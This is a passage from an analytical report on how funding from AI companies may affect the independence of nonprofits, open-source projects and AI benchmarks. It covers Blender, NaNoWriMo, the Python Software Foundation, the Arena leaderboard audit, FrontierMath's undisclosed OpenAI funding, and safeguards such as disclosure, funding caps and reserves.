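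The first draft allows contributors to use AI for code and text if they understand the result, take responsibility for it and disclose when a significant part came from a tool. They should not submit AI-generated images or 3D models. The second draft keeps the duty to understand and test everything but relaxes the general rule on disclosure. It also says that people should write their own descriptions and leave beginners' tasks to beginners, since reviewers spend time on those tasks to train new developers. Both drafts let reviewers close a submission without reading it if they strongly suspect it breaks the rules.

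The developers gave reasons for tolerating AI-written code that have nothing to do with Anthropic's money. Several argued that nobody can tell a good programmer's code from code that the same programmer wrote with AI, so a ban would only lead people to lie. Opponents replied that AI-written code raises the same problems of licensing and environmental harm as AI images, and that Blender should state its disapproval even if it can't enforce a ban. The drafts don't favour any particular company's tools. They mainly address the reviewers' shortage of time, which would exist without any corporate donor.

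### NaNoWriMo and its sponsor

Critics suspected that a sponsor had influenced what National Novel Writing Month (NaNoWriMo) said about AI. Chris Baty founded NaNoWriMo in 1999 as a challenge to write 50,000 words in a month, and it became a nonprofit in 2005. Volunteers ran its forums and local gatherings, and at its height hundreds of thousands of people took part, according to Publishers Weekly.

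At the end of August 2024, NaNoWriMo published a statement that neither supported nor condemned the use of AI in writing. According to 404 Media's *NaNoWriMo Says Condemning AI Is ‘Classist and Ableist’*, the organisers added that condemning AI outright had "classist and ableist undertones", partly because some writers need outside help. Many writers were furious. File 770's *Pixel Scroll 9/2/24* (2024) reported that Daniel José Older, Cass Morris and Rebecca Kim Wells resigned from the organisation's Writers Board within days. Maureen Johnson also left.

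NaNoWriMo had a new sponsor that year, ProWritingAid, a writing-software company that had added AI features to its product. Older accused the organisers of using the language of justice to cover "transparently business-based posturing", according to The Week's *A national writers nonprofit is the latest front in the war*. Other critics thought NaNoWriMo was putting its sponsor's interests ahead of its community's, according to The Decoder's *NaNoWriMo faces backlash after suggesting anti-AI attitudes are classist and ableist*.

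No published evidence shows that ProWritingAid shaped the statement. Critics pointed out that the sponsor sold AI features and that the statement suited its interests. This is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't establish who wrote the statement or why.

NaNoWriMo's earlier position on AI counts somewhat against the accusation. In 2023, the year before ProWritingAid appeared as a new sponsor, NaNoWriMo had already told participants that they were welcome to use AI if it helped them, though having ChatGPT write the whole novel would defeat the purpose. Only the attack on people who condemned AI was new, and a company that sells software to writers had little to gain from insulting them.

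NaNoWriMo also seems to have lost other sponsors because of the statement. Ellipsus, which makes a collaborative writing tool, publicly responded to the statement as sponsors began to leave, and Freewrite, which makes writing devices, disappeared from the list of sponsors without giving a reason, according to The Mary Sue. If the organisers meant to protect their sponsorship income, they misjudged badly. Anticipatory compliance is still possible, because NaNoWriMo had come to need sponsors more.

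When NaNoWriMo announced its closure in 2025, its interim executive director, Kilby Blades, said that the organisation had run a deficit in four of the past six years and covered the gaps from its reserves. Individual giving had fallen, and NaNoWriMo had tried to make up for it with merchandise and sponsorship. It was bringing in just over $1 million a year.

Jane Friedman, who reports on the publishing industry, concluded that the AI dispute was not the main cause of the decline. She also pointed to a child endangerment complaint that staff mishandled in 2023. It then emerged that the staff had never undergone background checks and that none of the 800 volunteers had completed the state's required child safety training.

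Blades called the closure "a logical outcome of longstanding circumstances, not a salacious tale of scandal". The dates support this explanation, though someone who runs a failing organisation has an obvious reason to prefer it. Participation had been falling for six years, so the decline began long before the statement on AI. The dispute may still have hastened the closure, since NaNoWriMo needed goodwill as donations fell, and it lost some of its best-known supporters a few months before it closed.

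NaNoWriMo's mistake was also harder to correct than Blender's. The Blender foundation could end the membership its users objected to, whereas NaNoWriMo's organisers had to deal with an insult in their statement, which they revised several times before settling on neutrality. Returning ProWritingAid's money might have reduced the suspicion, but it would not have withdrawn the insult.

### Python's quieter gift

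The Python Software Foundation, which oversees the Python programming language, announced in January 2026 that Anthropic was giving it $1.5 million over two years. The foundation's annual budget is around $5 million, according to Linuxiac's *Python Software Foundation Withdraws $1.5M U.S. Government Grant Over DEI Restrictions*. Relative to annual budget, the gift was about twice as large as Anthropic's membership would have been for Blender, but it caused much less trouble.

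| | Blender | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment | €240,000 | $750,000 |
| Compared with the steward's annual finances | About 8% of income | About 15% of budget |
| Planned duration | Renewable membership | Two years |
| Main stated use | Core development, including the Python API | Security |
| Typical users | Artists and animators | Programmers |

On Python's forum, 63 people liked the announcement. One reply called the gift "really cool", while another divided it by several far larger sums, up to $700 billion, apparently to show how little it cost the donor. Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation*, called it "outstanding news". He sits on the foundation's board, so his approval is better evidence of the foundation's view than of its contributors' views.

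Commenters on Lobsters, a discussion site for programmers, expressed more doubt in a thread started by pauloxnet. One worried that when an organisation has a single donor larger than all the others, that donor gains too much influence. Another thought that two or three large donors from the AI industry would be only slightly better, and wanted many donors from many industries. Counting funders does not show whether they share an interest. A third commenter suspected that Anthropic was trying to repair its reputation after a recent mistake, but others replied that companies take weeks or months to arrange such gifts.

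Few people objected to the gift, partly because almost every Python user would benefit from the work it funds, including those who dislike AI. The foundation runs the Python Package Index, an online library from which millions of programmers download code. Attackers upload malicious packages to it, and the foundation responds once somebody has found them. The foundation plans to use part of Anthropic's money for tools that check packages automatically when they arrive, and for a collection of known malware to help build those tools.

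Anthropic also benefits from its gift to the Python Software Foundation. Its systems depend on Python, so the gift looks as much like protection for its own operations as support for the community, according to It's FOSS's *After Rejecting US Government's Aid Over DEI*. Anthropic has been open about this kind of motive. When it gave the same amount to the Apache Software Foundation, Apache's announcement quoted Anthropic's chief information security officer, Vitaly Gudanets, describing the gift as an investment in systems that modern AI depends on. A donor with an interest in the project's security may be less worrying than one with no visible reason to give. The money does influence what the Python Software Foundation does first, but the foundation said the work was already on its security roadmap.

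The Python foundation had also shown that it would refuse money. In October 2025 it withdrew its application for a grant from the National Science Foundation, an American government agency. The grant, like Anthropic's gift, was worth $1.5 million over two years. Its terms restricted programmes that promote diversity, equity and inclusion, and would have let the agency reclaim money it had already paid. Several people on Lobsters thought the grant's conditions were far worse than those of Anthropic's gift.

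That refusal probably made contributors more willing to trust the foundation's judgement when it accepted Anthropic's money three months later. But it also left the foundation without money it had hoped for, which made the next offer harder to turn down. The foundation will face a harder test after two years, when it has to replace $750,000 a year, persuade Anthropic to renew or do less security work.

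Differences between the users also matter. Many programmers use AI tools every day, and Anthropic's gift did not make people ask who writes Python in the way that its Blender membership made them ask who makes art. A similar gift tied to a plan for AI to review every volunteer's code would have been a fairer comparison with Blender, and programmers might have reacted much worse to it.

### Godot's sponsor and its contribution rules

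Godot, a free program for making video games, may offer a better test of whether AI money changes a steward's decisions. Its maintainers explained in the Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (30 June 2026) that they could not keep up with code submissions, which AI had made much easier to produce but no easier to review. They also found the work demoralising, because they review code in their spare time partly to train newcomers and saw little point in teaching a machine.

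On 17 November the Godot Foundation (2026) welcomed the AI company Manus as a Platinum Sponsor. The Foundation disclosed that its announcement was part of the sponsorship. The announcement included a message from Manus and a link to the company's new tool for making games with AI. Manus hopes that people who make their first game with the tool will go on to explore Godot.

The sponsor benefits if making games with AI becomes normal, while the maintainers are trying to limit the burden of AI-written code. These aims can coexist, because a developer can sell a game made with AI without sending code to Godot. But they could conflict if the maintainers considered stricter rules. The June policy predates the announcement by more than four months, so researchers can use it as a baseline. If Godot later relaxes its rules, researchers can check whether the number of reviewers had grown or the quality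 of submissions had improved, either of which would explain the change without the sponsor's influence.

### Larger programmes of giving

AI companies also plan to give far more than these gifts. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each. A grant of that size would supply almost a quarter of the income of a charity that otherwise raised $1 million, but only 3 per cent for one that raised $10 million, so the smaller charity could come to depend on such grants while the larger one remained free to refuse them.

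In October 2026 Anthropic announced a permanent source of money for such giving. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes a Public Benefit Fund that would receive 5 per cent of the company's shares if stockholders approve. The board could add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rose by 50 per cent above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to groups of people, such as workers who lose income because of AI.

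The fund's value could therefore grow much faster than the company's. Suppose the company is worth $100 at the baseline, so the fund's 5 per cent is worth $5. If the company's value rises by half to $150 and the board adds the extra 2 per cent, the fund's 7 per cent is worth $10.50, more than double its original value.

Nonprofits that rely on the fund would then have some interest in Anthropic's success, as Mozilla has in Google's. This hardly matters for a food bank, because nothing it does will affect the company's value. It matters more for a group that advises governments on AI, because the rules it recommends could reduce the fund that it hopes will provide its next grant.

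Anthropic has promised that none of the shares in the fund will pay for lobbying or political giving. That promise doesn't clearly cover a nonprofit that takes a grant for other work and later comments on an AI regulation. In *Hall of Mirrors*, the grants made before companies and nonprofits commented on the same regulations were also charitable gifts, not lobbying payments.

The fund's legal form could make such patterns harder to find. Anthropic chose a limited liability company that it wholly owns, instead of a charity, so that it can switch between different kinds of giving, which may be useful if AI changes the job market quickly. But a limited liability company doesn't have to file the kind of public grant list that made *Hall of Mirrors* possible. Unless Anthropic publishes one, outsiders may have to compile their own from recipients' announcements.

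Anthropic has chosen a different structure for its local giving. In November the San Francisco Foundation (2026) announced that the company had committed $50 million through 2027 to Bay Area nonprofits, mainly in San Francisco. The money goes into a donor-advised fund, in which the donor recommends grants but the charity that holds the fund makes the final decision. This arrangement protects recipients from the donor only if the charity is willing to reject a recommendation, or to keep funding a group that has criticised the donor.

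OpenAI also funds newsrooms, where the conflict is more direct because reporters cover the company that is paying. An editor can truthfully say that OpenAI has never seen a story before publication and still assign fewer reporters to investigate AI companies than they would have without the money. Readers will never know about the stories that nobody was asked to write. A funder's promise to respect editorial independence does little to prevent this kind of anticipatory compliance.

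### Free tools and borrowed staff

AI companies can also donate their own products, which costs them less than donating the same value in cash. Anthropic offers nonprofits discounts on Claude and acknowledges that these discounts have commercial value as well as a public benefit. A charity that learns to work with one company's tools may keep paying for them after the discount ends, and its employees may recommend them elsewhere.

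In-kind gifts can create more dependence than their price suggests. Suppose a steward with a $2 million budget receives AI tools worth $40,000 a year. Over two years its staff build their procedures around them, and switching to another company's tools would now take $300,000 worth of staff time. If the steward is considering a rule and sees a 25 per cent chance that the company will withdraw the tools over it, the expected cost is:

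0.25 × ($300,000 + $40,000) = $85,000

A cash gift of $40,000 would put only $10,000 at risk. Measures of revenue concentration would not show this difference, because they count the tools as 2 per cent of the budget or leave them out. The steward could make switching easier by storing its data in standard formats and occasionally testing other tools, but few busy organisations do this while they are happy with their supplier.

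Volunteers can become dependent in the same way, even if the steward has accepted no gifts. In the Blender discussion about AI-written code, one programmer disliked needing an account with "some evil empire" and feared that open-source developers would lose the independence they had gained from the makers of commercial programming tools. The same programmer thought banning all AI help would do Blender too much harm, because many new programmers would refuse to work without it. Another participant warned that these expensive tools could not stay free for long.

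A steward can come to depend on borrowed staff for their knowledge. If an AI company lends a steward an engineer to build the steward's new search system, the steward may have nobody else who can repair it. When the secondment ends, the steward has to ask the company for an extension, hire a replacement or live with a system it doesn't understand. This can happen even if the engineer behaves impeccably and never mentions the company's wishes.

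Gifts that pay for a steward's own staff avoid part of this difficulty. Some of Anthropic's gift to the Python Software Foundation will support the foundation's Developer in Residence programme, which pays people to work on the language and its community's needs. The foundation can decide what those developers do and make sure others understand their work. It would still have to find another way to pay their salaries if the gift ended.

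A recipient's staff can also spend time on work that benefits the company. The Blender Lab built the connector for Claude, and somebody will have to maintain it as both programs change. If the foundation's developers do this, they will still be working to make Anthropic's product more useful long after Blender has spent the donation.

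## Platforms that rank or test their funders' products

Leaderboards and benchmarks have a sharper conflict of interest than Wikipedia or Blender, because they exist to judge the products of AI companies that help pay for them. Few of Wikipedia's articles and none of Blender's features are about its AI funders. A slightly better score is valuable in itself, so a funder doesn't need a favour on a side issue such as a content rule. Bias in a score is also harder to notice than a missing feature in Blender, because nobody can tell by looking at a score of 1,315 that it should have been 1,300.

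### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can compare AI models for free. Its founders renamed it LMArena in 2025 and later Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, and two models chosen by the platform answer it side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. Hiding the names prevents people from voting for a model because they recognize the brand.

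Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used in sport. It gives each AI model a strength, π, and assumes that the probability of model *i* beating model *j* is:

P(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

A computer finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes. Beating a strong opponent raises a model's score more than beating a weak one, and the method can compare two models that were never paired if they faced some of the same opponents. Arena displays the strengths on a scale borrowed from chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning and a lead of 15 points means winning about 52 per cent of the time.

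### From research project to company

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Arena in 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), their paper about it, acknowledges the venture capital firm a16z and the AI company Together AI among the sponsors, and Google and Microsoft among the other supporters. Some of the companies whose models Arena ranked were therefore supporting it before it had anything to sell.

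In April 2025, LMArena's founders announced a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., and promised that no corporate entity would influence its testing, as SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025) reported. The next month, the company raised $100 million from investors led by a16z and the University of California's investment arm. LMArena said at the time that commercial sustainability should "never come at the cost of community trust or great science".

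That September, LMArena began selling AI developers and other businesses evaluations that use the site's visitors to test how well models perform. Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. By June 2026 its revenue was running at $100 million a year, up from $30 million in December, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported that it raised another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

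Arena's customers pay for the testing they use, so they can cut their spending quickly. Sacra, which analyses private companies, infers from Arena's rapid growth that its early revenue came from a small number of large customers. If so, much of Arena's income depends on companies it ranks.

Arena also depends on its voters, who had cast more than 82 million unpaid votes by June 2026. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, told them in *$100M in eight months* that their votes help "sustain a free and independent platform". Voters could leave if they stopped believing this, but they also get free use of expensive models, which gives them a reason to stay whoever funds Arena.

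### What the 2025 audit found

The most detailed criticism of the platform covers a period before it sold evaluations. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million comparisons of 243 models from 42 developers, made between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that companies could test several unreleased models under made-up names and publish only the score of the one they released.

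Meta privately tested 27 models shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google privately tested ten between January and March 2025. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found no private tests by academic laboratories. Its conference version says that an unnamed company tested 27 private versions before publishing one that ranked second.

Companies also got very different amounts of data from the site's users. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4 per cent of it and Google 19.2 per cent, while the developers of 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, together received 29.7 per cent. A single model from Google or OpenAI could appear in up to 34 per cent of a day's comparisons, but no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3 per cent. A company that runs its own model also sees every prompt sent to it, whereas developers who rely on another company to host their models could often request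 only a fifth of the data from them.

These prompts are useful because users repeat them. About 7 per cent of the prompts in one sample from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. To estimate the advantage, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. They compared each copy with a Llama model on ArenaHard, which uses 500 prompts from the site and an AI judge, and also tested each copy on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

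| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on the Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate on prompts like Arena's but did not improve its general knowledge. A company with plenty of this data could therefore climb the leaderboard without improving its model at other tasks.

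The audit also found that the platform had almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though its public list of retired models included only 47. It had retired about 88 per cent of open models and 80 per cent of proprietary ones. A retired model keeps a score based on old prompts, which can mislead if users later ask for different things. For example, the English share of prompts fell from over 80 per cent to nearly 50 per cent in less than two years.

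Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. They say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than proprietary ones. Because they had a commercial reason to criticise the platform, which they disclosed, the platform's reply is worth reading closely.

### How choosing the best score raises it

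Suppose a company tests ten versions of a model that are all equally good, with a true score of 1,300. Each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, so luck will put some versions above 1,300 and others below. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so if the company publishes only its best result:

expected gain = 1.54 × 10 ≈ 15 points

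| Equally good versions tested | Expected gain from publishing only the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

A company that gets only one attempt can expect to finish 15 points behind a competitor that has an equally good model but gets more attempts. This can happen without payment or bad intent, even when the platform counts every vote honestly and the competitor publishes a score its model actually received.

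A standard error of 10 points is realistic. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. Four other models ranked between the two copies. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins overlap and the difference is statistical noise. This is true, since identical models would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. But it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that picks its best score benefits from noise.

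The reply's stronger point is that a model's advantage shrinks after release, because the luck in the earlier votes doesn't carry over to new ones. If the public casts as many votes as the testers did, the expected gain in the example falls from 15 points to about 8, and with nine times as many it falls to 1.5. LMArena estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it falls to zero as more votes arrive. However, the advantage is greatest just after release, when companies are announcing their scores.

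Singh and colleagues' simulations produced much larger gains, but their paper reports the size inconsistently, giving about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. The platform objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the scores vary. With a standard error near 10, gains this large would require versions that really differ in quality, in which case the company is partly choosing a better model.

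LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is reasonable if the version that wins the most votes is also the most useful and is the one people can then get. Neither condition was clearly met with Llama 4, because Meta's entry was an experimental version customised to appeal to voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the platform said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the downloadable version to the site.

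Similar problems affect benchmarks with fixed questions, though selection inflates scores less when a company's versions resemble each other. Similar versions tend to get the same questions wrong, so testing another one adds less chance of a lucky high score. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated that testing 27 related versions could require the same statistical allowance as testing 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

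Of 394 pairs of neighbouring models checked on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 had gaps too small to show that the higher model was better, even before allowing for selection. When models are this close, a few points gained by chance can move one past several competitors.

### The platform's defence and its new rules

LMArena denied favouring big companies. It said it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could test as many versions as LMArena had room for. It also said it had helped Cohere itself test nine versions since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues had already addressed part of this, saying that Cohere had never tested privately before their study and that the four private versions they counted on the main site were part of that study. Still, LMArena's figures for OpenAI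 and xAI are hard to reconcile with the simple view that the biggest companies get whatever they want.

The platform also said that open models accounted for 40.9 per cent of its activity, and accused the researchers of leaving many of them out. The published paper gives a similar total of 38.6 per cent, made up of 29.7 per cent for open-weight models and 8.9 per cent for fully open-source ones. The platform was also right that ArenaHard, which uses an AI judge, is not the same as a live vote by people.

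A rule that applies to everyone can still favour companies that can afford to build dozens of model versions. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, follows only some of the five recommendations that Singh and colleagues made.

| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Not adopted; companies get the results privately and can withdraw a model |
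| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Not adopted; companies can test several, as capacity allows |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Show models fairly, with priority for uncertain scores | Public models usually have equal chances, with some adjustments |
| Disclose which models have been retired | Adopted, with a public list |

Arena made other changes that address specific criticisms. On 18 September 2025, two days after launching its paid service, it introduced a "preliminary" label for models that companies had tested anonymously before release, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The label stays until enough new votes arrive, to warn readers that a score may be high by chance. A company that wants a score at launch for a model not yet on general release must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model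 it tested, a rule aimed at the kind of confusion that Llama 4 caused.

The rules do less about unequal access to data. Arena still gives companies conversations from tests of their unreleased models, so a company that tests more versions can learn more about what voters like.

None of this shows that companies bought better scores. The private tests in the audit took place at least five months before Arena sold its first evaluation, so evaluation fees can't explain them, and the audit can't show whether paying customers have done better since. Arena publishes its ranking code and a log of changes to its method, so outsiders could check whether a change helped a customer. But it releases only a fraction of its votes, which limits what they could verify.

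### FrontierMath and its hidden sponsor

The research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. The best models then available solved less than 2 per cent of them. On 20 December OpenAI presented its o3 model, which solved just over 25 per cent, as Fortune (2025) reported. The public learned that day that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

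Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's funding either. A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained about this in January 2025. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised, and the organisation explained the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It could see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was still preparing as a holdout set. OpenAI would see only the questions for those 50. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. This let OpenAI, unlike its competitors, measure its progress on the benchmark whenever it liked.

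The contract also required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before naming the company publicly. Epoch asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3. That explains why the public didn't know, but the contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Because the mathematicians didn't know, any who objected to working for an AI company had lost the chance to refuse.

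Epoch's first attempt at reassurance made things worse. Besiroglu said the holdout set could be used to check OpenAI's results independently, but the project's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, then said the set did not exist yet, according to bruce's summary of the dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Decoder reported that Glazer believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the holdout set. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development at all.

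The secrecy damaged trust in the benchmark, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI cheated. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10 per cent. That result doesn't show whether OpenAI cheated, because the public version was not the one OpenAI had presented in December, and Epoch used a different selection of problems.

A holdout set of 50 problems can also detect only a large advantage. Suppose a model solves 25 per cent of the 250 problems whose solutions its developer has seen. If seeing them made no difference, the model should also solve about 25 per cent of the other 50, but luck could easily raise or lower that score by 12 percentage points. A score of 18 per cent would therefore give Epoch little evidence either way, though a score of 5 per cent would be very suspicious.

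Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they take part, and to disclose both publicly without waiting to be asked. It also began contacting the mathematicians individually. It did not end its relationship with OpenAI, which commissioned a further set of even harder problems. The promises address the secrecy and the holdout set reduces OpenAI's advantage, but OpenAI still owns the original problems.

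### Dependence on access

A platform that refused all money from AI companies would still need their models. Before Arena became a company, it relied on grants and donations for money and on companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for access to their leading models, according to *AI benchmarking platform Chatbot Arena forms a new company*. Singh and colleagues note that the site could use many models for free, which was in effect an in-kind gift.

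Dependence on access is in one way worse than dependence on money, because finding more funders doesn't reduce it. A steward that loses a $1 million sponsor can look for another, but only Google can supply Google's models, and a leaderboard without them is incomplete.

How much power this gives a company depends on what the platform needs. Once a company sells a model to the public, it can deny the platform access only by singling it out, and others would probably notice. A company has much more freedom to decide who sees an unreleased model. By the time LMArena published *Celebrating Community Impact*, Arena had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models and about 400 evaluations of public ones. Previews of unreleased models give people a reason to visit the site, and a company that disliked a new rule could stop offering them.

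This gives Arena a reason to keep private scores private even if no company has asked it to. If it published them all, companies would lose the advantage of testing many versions and might test elsewhere. Arena's reason may also be innocent, since companies may not want every failed prototype made public. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses, but they see no good reason to let companies hide the scores. Without records of how Arena made the decision, outsiders can't tell whether it was protecting its access, its revenue or reasonable confidentiality.

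Arena has some power over the companies whose models it ranks, and it can demand more of them the more they want to appear on its leaderboard. AI companies routinely cite its rankings when they launch a model, and its only direct competitor, Yupp, closed in March 2026, as The Next Web reported. A leading company that withdrew its models would lose useful publicity and make people wonder whether it feared a poor ranking.

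An evaluator can reduce its dependence on the companies it judges by writing and owning its test questions, paying the ordinary price for access and testing only models that are already on sale. But it then has to wait until a model is released, by which time the company has already published scores of its own choosing.

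## Rules meant to protect independence, and how they have worked

Nonprofits have many rules for keeping funders out of their decisions, but researchers have tested few of them. Most of the evidence comes from organisations' accounts of their own rules and from disputes that broke out despite a rule. Researchers have tested disclosure, however, and one well-known experiment had a discouraging result.

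### Disclosure

Disclosing who funds an organisation lets other people look for the funder's influence and allow for it, but doesn't remove that influence. A regulator who knows which commenters a company has funded can correct for the subsidy, but most readers have to guess how much to correct.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked participants to estimate the value of a jar of coins that they had seen briefly from a distance, with help from an adviser who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and the researchers disclosed this conflict to some estimators but not to others.

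Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when their conflict of interest was secret and $24 when it was disclosed. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough, and they earned less than those who did not know. The researchers suggest that advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned.

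The advisers were strangers with no reputation to protect, whereas a steward makes decisions for years in front of the same contributors. The result is most worrying for platforms whose judgements users can't check. If a leaderboard discloses that a company is a customer, readers still can't tell whether its model's score is too high, or by how much. A dated list of payments would be more useful, because researchers could compare decisions made before and after each payment.

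Disclosure also depends on people recognising that they have something to disclose. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found several papers in which researchers named an industry funder and still declared no competing interests. They think most such researchers are sincere and regard their ties to industry as irrelevant. Their remedies include repeated prompts during publication, a database of interests shared between journals, and retraction for serious failures to disclose. These would make disclosures more complete, but readers would still have to decide how much to discount the findings.

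Secrecy is usually worse for the nonprofit, as GLAAD found over its funding from AT&T.

### Limits on a funder's share

A cap on a funder's share of income limits how much a nonprofit would lose if the funder left. For *Cross-sector Partnerships for Sustainability*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Düsseldorf, Feilhauer (2020) interviewed partnership managers at 12 nonprofits that campaign on public issues and also work with large companies. One conservation group limited corporate partnerships to about 10 per cent of its total income, so that it would survive even if every company left. Because the cap applies to all companies combined, it still works when they share an interest.

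The Wikimedia Foundation's board has set a much higher ceiling for Wikimedia Enterprise, at 30 per cent of the foundation's planned revenue. Enterprise supplied only 4 per cent in 2024–25, and at the foundation's present size it would have to earn about $62 million to reach the limit. The ceiling has therefore never forced the foundation to turn a customer away, and nobody knows whether the board would enforce it or raise it. The ceiling keeps Enterprise a secondary source of income, but the foundation would still be in serious trouble if it lost 30 per cent of its revenue at once.

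Strict caps on corporate funding are expensive for organisations that already rely on it. Blender's published figures for 2024 roughly fit an income of €3.1 million, with €1.6 million from individuals and €1.5 million from companies. On that split, if the Blender Foundation adopted the conservation group's 10 per cent cap, it could keep only about €178,000 of the corporate money, and its income would fall by more than 40 per cent.

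A cap of 10 per cent of income on each donor would have cost Blender far less, but it would have allowed Anthropic's membership, which was worth about 8 per cent. Caps limit the influence a donor gains from being able to withdraw its money, but many of Blender's users objected to the company itself. Caps can also leave out free software, borrowed engineers and access to unreleased models, unless the organisation counts what it would cost to replace them.

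### Unrestricted gifts, reserves and endowments

An unrestricted gift stops a donor from steering work through conditions. Blender's two announcements about Anthropic's money differ slightly here. The Blender Foundation first gave the Python API as an example of what the membership would support, while Siddi later said only that the donation would go to core activities, like every other donation.

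But an unrestricted gift can be harder to lose than a restricted one. A steward can cancel a named feature if a company stops paying for it, but may have to dismiss people if the company stops a gift that covers salaries and servers. The American Academy of Pediatric Dentistry's leaders described Coca-Cola's $1 million as unrestricted, and they still became more defensive of soft drinks. Unrestricted money protects a recipient best when it arrives all at once or under a contract that obliges the donor to keep paying.

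Reserves give an organisation time to find other funders. Suppose a steward that spends $10 million a year loses a company that gave $4 million a year. The steward replaces none of that money in the first year, half in the second and all of it from the third. It needs $6 million in reserve to avoid cuts, or about seven months of spending. A three-month reserve, the target Blender was already missing in 2024, would run out in the eighth month.

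An endowment offers more lasting protection, because the organisation spends the returns and a past donor can't take the money back. But most stewards can't raise enough for one. A steward that spends 4 per cent of its endowment each year would need $100 million to replace $4 million in annual funding. The protection is weaker if the donor pays in instalments, or gives its own shares and the nonprofit keeps them.

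Reserves can also let an organisation put off changes it needs to make. NaNoWriMo's savings covered its deficits for years but didn't give people a reason to come back.

### Separating fundraising from decisions

Many organisations try to separate the people who raise money from those who make editorial or technical decisions. This can block direct requests from funders, and it makes it harder for fundraisers to gain power over their colleagues. Wikipedia's separation is unusually strong because Wikimedia Enterprise's staff sell data delivery, while volunteers write the articles.

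The separation between fundraising and research often fails at the top of an organisation, where one person is responsible for both. At New America, Slaughter dealt with Google as a donor and also supervised Lynn, who criticised the company. A rule that kept junior fundraisers out of research would have made no difference to that dispute.

Such protections can also fail when the funder controls something the independent staff need. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe Meta's research with academics on the 2020 American election. The academic leaders could choose their own team, but only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. The project's independent observer called it "independence by permission".

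The researchers had published their plans in advance so that nobody could quietly change the analysis. But during the study Meta introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced the amount of harmful content on its platforms. The journals' reviewers and editors did not know about the measures when they assessed the work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to factories only while somebody measures the pollution. The measures may well have been a sensible precaution during an election, but they changed what the academics were studying, and the academics' control over the analysis couldn't prevent that.

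A leaderboard has a similar weakness. Even if its owner forbids sales staff to discuss rankings with the people who calculate them, a customer can still improve its position by testing ten versions of a model and publishing only the one that scores best.

### Gift-acceptance policies

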